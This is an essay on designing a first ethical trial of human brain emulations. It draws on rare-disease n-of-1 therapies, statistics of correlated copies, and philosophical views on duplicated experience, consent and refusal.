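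KJ Muldoon was born in 2024 with severe CPS1 deficiency, which left his liver unable to clear ammonia. About half of babies with the condition die in early infancy. Doctors in Philadelphia treated him with a gene editor designed for his own mutation about seven months after his diagnosis, according to *Advances in CRISPR Base Editing*. He received 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight at about seven months old and 0.3 mg per kilogram at about eight months. The team said it chose a very low first dose to evaluate safety, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Breakthrough gene therapy saves infant with rare metabolic disease*. After that dose KJ could eat the normal amount of protein for his age, Scientific American reports, and after the second his doctors could reduce his medicines. He has since had a third and final dose. His liver enzymes rose for a while, but he had no serious side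 effects. *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism* rightly treats the case as proof that such a therapy can be made in time, not as evidence that the approach works in general.

Milasen wears off over months, so the girl's doctors could have lowered her exposure by waiting. A gene edit is permanent, and each of KJ's infusions added to the last. An emulation that moves up through the levels falls between these two cases, because restoring an earlier snapshot undoes the damage from a bad run, but the emulation will still have experienced that run.

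### What regulators have proposed

In November 2025 two senior FDA officials, Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, proposed a way to approve therapies like KJ's, and in February 2026 the agency issued draft guidance. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances A "Plausible Mechanism" Framework For Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) explains that the legal standard for approval stays the same. The guidance describes how a company can meet that standard with very few patients, and the first study in people may also support approval. In its press release, the FDA asks companies to identify the abnormality that causes the disease, show that the therapy acts on it, and compare treated patients with the well-documented course of the untreated disease. A company could later add versions of the therapy for mutations that the original trial did not include.

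The plan's future is uncertain. According to BioSpace's *Post-Makary, new rare disease framework faces fresh uncertainty* (2026), Prasad left the agency days before a May workshop on the framework, and Makary left a week after it.

Some developers already carry doses over from one patient to the next. The non-profit n-Lorem makes the same type of drug as milasen for people whose mutation is known in fewer than 30 patients worldwide. According to *Addressing the needs of nano-rare patients*, these drugs behave so similarly that experience with many thousands of patients justifies a standard starting dose, escalation scheme and maximum dose.

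A committee might similarly let the hundredth human emulation start at a level that most of the previous 99 had tolerated, if it used the same scanning method, neuron models and software. The first emulation would have no such predecessors. Even in medicine, inferring safety from similar cases can fail. In 2022 doctors reported that two children given another custom drug of milasen's type had developed hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain.

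The donor's own recordings, made in sleep, under anaesthesia and under mild stress, would be a rough equivalent of the FDA's comparison with untreated patients. They would show how that brain behaved before anyone copied it, but not how an emulation normally behaves when it learns what it is, because nobody has recorded that.

### One life, four copies or four donors

Suppose a committee has approved four waking levels, all at the same slow speed. The first is 2 subjective minutes in a quiet room, the second 10 minutes in the same room, the third 10 minutes with a visitor, and the fourth 30 minutes with a visitor and memory tests. The team could take one emulation through all four levels, start a fresh copy of one scan at each level, or scan a new donor for each.

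| | One emulation climbs | A fresh copy at each level | A new donor at each level |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the team learns | How one individual copes as it goes higher | How the levels compare for one donor, without the effects of earlier runs | How different people cope, but with level and person mixed together |
| What carries over | Memories, habits, trust and any damage | Nothing but the staff's experience | Nothing but the staff's experience |
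| Possible persons at risk | One | One to four, depending on how one counts copies | Four |
| First wakings | One | Four | Four |
| What the laboratory owes afterwards | One continuing life | Up to four lives that began as the same person | Four lives, and support for four families |

An emulation that moves up through the dose levels would be 52 subjective minutes old at the end. It could compare the levels in its own words and say before each one whether it wanted to go on. It would go through the first waking, possibly the worst part, only once.

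The weakness of this design is that the emulation accumulates experience as the level rises. By the start of the fourth level, it has lived for 22 minutes. If it then panics, the cause may be the tests, its age, or something the visitor said at level 3. In Simon's terms, α might be positive because small errors and loneliness build up, or negative because the emulation gets used to its situation. One series of rising levels can't show which explanation is right. Staff could learn a little by returning to a lower level that has already gone well, as doctors sometimes alternate a drug and a placebo in the same patient.

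Fresh copies remove that confusion because each starts from the same snapshot. But every copy has to learn that it is a copy and that the donor has died. The fourth copy's first run also lasts 30 minutes and includes tests. It hasn't had the shorter runs that made that step look reasonable, so it can't draw on them when deciding whether to refuse. Afterwards there are four individuals who remember the same childhood but have had different experiences since waking, and any of them might want to go on living. A laboratory that promised its emulation running time outside the trial would owe that time to all four. It would be tempted to treat the copies as disposable because it can always start another.

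Only new donors can show how much people differ. But if the third donor's emulation panics, nobody can tell whether the dose level or the person caused it. The usual remedy is to add subjects. As long as scanning destroys the brain, each added subject requires a donor who is close to death, and a connectome for each would take a large share of any budget.

Simon's designs raise the dose within a patient and also start each new patient at a higher dose than the last one started at. This saves time and spares patients from weak doses, but slow escalation and weak doses are not problems in an emulation trial. A second donor's emulation should start at the lowest waking level even if the first did well, because the first may have been unusually hardy. If all goes well, the second could then move up faster.

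Repairs complicate the climbing design. If staff pause the emulation at level 3 and find a fault in the neuron model, they can correct the model in the paused emulation, which could then lose its memories of the first two levels. Or they can build a corrected emulation from the original scan, which has no such memories and is another possible person. The second option is safer engineering, but it leaves the faulty emulation in storage with a claim to repair. If the team makes five repairs this way, it will have exposed six possible persons in a trial meant to have one.

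### Why six copies are not six subjects

Copies are cheap, so a team might hope to make up for a shortage of donors by running many of them. The arithmetic is against it. If *n* independent measurements each have variance σ², their average has variance σ²/*n*. If every pair of measurements has correlation *r*, the variance of the average is

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*

The effective sample size is the number of independent measurements that would give the same variance:

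effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

When survey statisticians interview several people in one household, they calculate the effective sample size as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of people and ρ is the correlation between their answers. For six copies of an emulation with a correlation of 0.9, this gives 6 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.1 independent subjects.

| Correlation between copies | 2 copies | 6 copies | 30 copies | Any number of copies |
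|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 7.7 | Under 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | Under 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.11 | Under 1.12 |

The effective number of subjects can never exceed 1/*r*. If *r* is 0.9, even a million copies are equivalent to little more than one subject. Six copies that all ran without harm would lower the upper limit on the harm rate only slightly, from 95 percent after one harmless run to about 94 percent.

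Nobody knows the value of *r*, the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between scans rather than between runs of the same scan. Suppose that one scan in ten has a flaw that makes its emulation panic in 90 percent of runs, while emulations from the other scans panic in 1 percent. Then *r* is about 0.8, and six copies count as 1.2 subjects. A harm that depends on what a visitor happens to say would have a much lower *r*, so extra copies would add real evidence about it. The harms that worry designers most come from flaws in the scan or the model, such as missing synapses and badly fitted receptors, which all copies of an emulation would share.

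Emulations of different donors wouldn't be fully independent either, because they would share software. If the correlation *r* between donors were 0.3, six donors would count as 2.4 independent subjects. Drug trials have a milder version of this problem when all the patients come from one hospital.

The formula applies to emulations in general. But copies of this donor's emulation are excellent evidence of whether it will be safe in its next run, and six calm copies are better evidence than one.

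### The same person under two levels

Doctors can't observe the same patient on and off a drug at once, so they compare groups or compare a patient's condition with that patient's earlier condition. The girl in Boston shows how little the second method can establish. Operators of an emulation could start one copy of a snapshot at level 2 and another at level 3 and give both the same random numbers, so that any difference between the copies must come from the level.

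Copies of one emulation are nearly useless for estimating a general rate of harm because their outcomes are highly correlated, but the same correlation makes them very good for measuring the effect of a level. The difference between two measurements has variance 2σ²(1 − *r*), where σ² is the variance of each measurement and *r* is the correlation between them. When *r* is 0.9, this is a tenth of the variance for two unrelated emulations, so one pair of copies measures the effect as precisely as ten unrelated pairs. The result applies only to that donor unless the level affects everyone alike.

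A brain-sized network probably amplifies tiny differences, so once one copy's inputs change, the two copies will soon diverge in ways that have little to do with the level. To learn how far copies drift apart by chance, the team would have to run a few pairs at the same level with different random numbers.

The best use of the method would be finding the cause of a problem. Suppose that an emulation starts to panic at minute six, the software pauses it, and staff have saved its state from minute five. They could run copies from that state with the visitor silent, with a different heartbeat in the simulated body, or with a suspect parameter corrected, and see which change prevents the panic. But at least some of the copies would panic again, solely to help staff find the cause.

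Staff could make most of these comparisons under simulated anaesthesia, by running two settings in a sedated copy and checking whether its brain waves, seizure threshold and response to a simulated pulse match the donor's recordings. A sedated copy might still feel something, but the expected suffering is much lower than in a waking pair. Comparing waking copies at different levels seems hard to justify in a first trial, because it mainly adds precision that the committee doesn't need.

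### Whether a copy is a new subject

In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent imagines Alice, a terminally ill 21-year-old whose brain is intact. Scientists can scan her and emulate the rest of a good life for her. They can run that life *N* times, identically, or run a different life for each of *N* people. The runs are cut off from the world and from each other, so only the lives themselves matter. Kent asks whether the *N* identical runs are worth as much as the *N* different lives.

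Simple addition gives the two options equal value. Kent describes two intuitions against that answer. According to replication futility, the repeats add nothing, since the universe already contains Alice's life. Replication inferiority is the weaker view that the repeats are worth less than other people's lives would be. Kent's reason for futility is that if consciousness depends only on how information is processed, it may not matter how many machines do the processing. It is also hard to say what counts as one machine, because an engineer could regard each wire in a circuit as two thinner wires side by side, and then one computer would already be two. Kent doesn't settle the matter, but he finds it hard to escape the feeling that creating a billion identical Alices is worse than creating a billion different people.

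Nick Bostrom defended the opposite view in *Quantity of Experience* (2006), arguing that two brains in identical states have two experiences. If they had only one, then in a universe large enough to contain every possible experience, nobody could add to or reduce the suffering, and preventing pain would be pointless. He accepted the strange consequence that machines built from partly separate or unreliable components might have a fractional number of experiences.

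Bostrom's argument is stronger for anyone designing a trial. Kent assumes that the lives are good, but a committee has to worry about bad ones. If repeating an experience adds nothing, a laboratory could replay the same minute of terror a hundred times while looking for a bug and do no more harm than by running it once. Few people drawn to replication futility for happy lives would accept that. Kent also notes that people value an eleventh orange less because they have had enough oranges, and that this doesn't apply to Alice, since no run remembers the others. It doesn't apply to pain either, because each copy would feel it for the first time. He mentions a sense that it would be unfair to give Alice *N* lives and other people none. Harmful runs would be more unfair, because one donor's copies would bear all the harm.

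The philosopher Derek Parfit considered a person who is scanned, destroyed and rebuilt in two places. He thought this was about as good as ordinary survival for the original, even though it doubles the years to be lived. Kent takes this as a hint that Parfit leaned towards replication futility. But Parfit was writing about what the original should hope for. Once both successors exist, each can be in pain, regardless of how the original would have rated the arrangement.

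Kent extends his argument to runs that are almost identical. Briefly changing the shade of one pixel that a copy sees surely leaves the value of its life almost the same, so whatever reduces the value of exact repeats should reduce the value of near repeats too. This matters less in a trial, because comparing two levels is informative only if the copies end up in different states, such as one calm and one frightened. Their experiences are then far from identical, and replication futility gives no reason to discount either.

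A protocol can therefore count copies differently for harm and for evidence without contradiction. For harm, every run counts in full, and every copy that has diverged counts as a subject with its own right to stop. For evidence, all the copies of one scan count as roughly one subject. Counting every run in full will have been unnecessary care if replication futility is true, but a laboratory that wrongly assumed futility might have multiplied someone's suffering by the number of runs.

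### The donor's consent and the emulation's refusal

A donor could agree to the trial, and the emulation could then wake and refuse to continue. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Rothblatt compares making a mindclone to plastic surgery. She thinks people may go from one instance of themselves to two, just as they may change their faces as often as they like. On her view, any pain or fear happens to an existing person who asked for the change.

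Even if she is right about identity, the donor's consent can't outweigh the refusal. If the emulation is the donor, its refusal is a later decision by the same person, who now knows what the run is like, and a patient's later refusal overrides earlier consent. If the emulation is someone else, the donor never had the authority to consent on its behalf to anything it now rejects. The emulation can therefore end the run in either case, although the reason the first waking might be permissible depends on which theory of identity is right.

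The best objection to stopping when an emulation refuses comes from psychiatry. Some people with recurring psychosis sign a statement, while well, asking doctors to treat them during the next episode even if they refuse. A donor might similarly write that the emulation will probably be confused at first and that staff should ignore its protests for five minutes. The donor might well be right, but psychiatrists override refusals because an untreated patient may come to serious harm, whereas a paused emulation doesn't deteriorate. The donor's statement could reasonably allow staff to wake the emulation once more after a pause, in calmer conditions, but it shouldn't allow them to continue a run despite a refusal.

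One copy's refusal should also affect the others. If *p* is the share of emulations in general that would refuse and *r* is the correlation between copies, then after one copy has refused, the chance that the next will refuse is

*p* + *r*(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 10 percent and *r* is 0.9, that probability is 91 percent. A calm, considered refusal by one copy is strong evidence that other copies of the same scan would also refuse, so staff should stop starting new runs from that scan. This also makes the design with a fresh copy at each level fragile, since one refusal could end it, however well the other copies had coped.

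If a future scanner left donors alive, a donor might regret taking part and want the emulation switched off, while the emulation might want to live and the laboratory might want its data. The donor should be able to withdraw an unused scan, but not to end a running emulation. The laboratory's interest in the data gives it no claim over the scan or the emulation.

In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Yana Feygin, Kelly Morris and Roman Yampolskiy ask whether an emulation has to fulfil a contract that the original signed, and whether it would be ethical to terminate an emulation that stopped work because it no longer saw the value of the project. They leave both questions open. Under research ethics, the emulation would not have to fulfil the contract, because no participant can sign away the right to leave a trial. Similarly, courts in Britain and the United States generally won't force people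 to perform personal services, even under a contract they signed themselves. Terminating an emulation for refusing to work would punish it for using its right to leave.

### Choosing the first donor

Feygin and her co-authors suggest that the first donors should be volunteers aged 21 to 65 who are satisfied with their lives, friendly, compassionate and good at describing their feelings. They exclude people with a serious brain injury, dementia, stroke or certain psychiatric disorders, and anyone with a conviction for violence. They also exclude the research team and its relatives, because colleagues might feel pressure to volunteer and the team couldn't stay objective about a friend. The Human Genome Project similarly barred its laboratory staff from donating DNA.

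Candidates would fill in an application, take a deliberately long set of personality tests, and then live with the researchers for as long as the project could afford, which would give them time to understand the decision and withdraw. Uploading reduces the privacy of everyone a donor has known, so the proposal extends informed consent and later support to the donor's family. It also favours uploading several people from different cultures, so that each donor has others who share the experience.

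Some of these criteria, though meant to protect humanity, would also protect the emulation. A donor who describes feelings well gives staff a better chance of noticing harm. Excluding people with psychosis makes practical sense whatever their character, because staff would struggle to tell the old illness from a new fault. The long stay with the researchers would give staff time to make the recordings they would later rely on.

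Other parts don't suit a first trial. The tedious tests are meant to weed out less interested candidates, but the most eager may be those who believe most firmly that they will live forever, and they are the least likely to weigh the risks. The age limit and the promise of lifelong support assume that the donor survives the scan, but current methods would kill a healthy 30-year-old volunteer. The first donor would have to be someone who was already dying, whose illness had spared the brain, and who could still explain the risks clearly a few weeks after first hearing them.

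A trial designer would add three requirements. The donor should have woken from a general anaesthetic at least once without severe confusion, since the emulation will have to do something similar. Someone the donor loves should be willing to be the familiar voice in the room, perhaps for years. The donor should also have thought about refusing and told that person what a serious refusal would sound like.

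### Whether one subject at a time can work

The most workable design seems to be to create one emulation of one donor and escalate the dose within that emulation, running copies only under simulated anaesthesia. This exposes the fewest possible persons, lets researchers ask the emulation before each step, and involves only one first waking. Apart from the emulation itself, doctors have already done everything the design requires with single patients.

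The laboratory would be under pressure to run more than one emulation at a time. As Kent points out, copying an emulation would probably cost far less than scanning another brain, and a team that had spent billions on one scan would find it hard to leave a single emulation paused while a committee deliberated. The committee should decide the number of copies and the purpose of each before the scan.

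The other difficulty is the laboratory's obligations to the emulation after the trial. The four waking levels take about 28 hours of computing at 1/32 of real time, but an emulation that finished the trial well and wanted to live could have only about 11 days of experience a year at that speed until computers improved. It could choose to wait in storage for faster ones, but the people it knew would grow old in the meantime. The laboratory should explain this to the donor before the donor agrees, and to the emulation before it decides whether to go on.

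The design can show that a particular emulation tolerates a particular level, the kind of result milasen's doctors had, but it provides little evidence about the next donor's odds. Ruling out a harm rate of one in ten would take about thirty independent subjects without a harmful event, and so at least thirty scans. Until scanning is cheap enough for that, every new emulation would have to start again at the lowest waking level.
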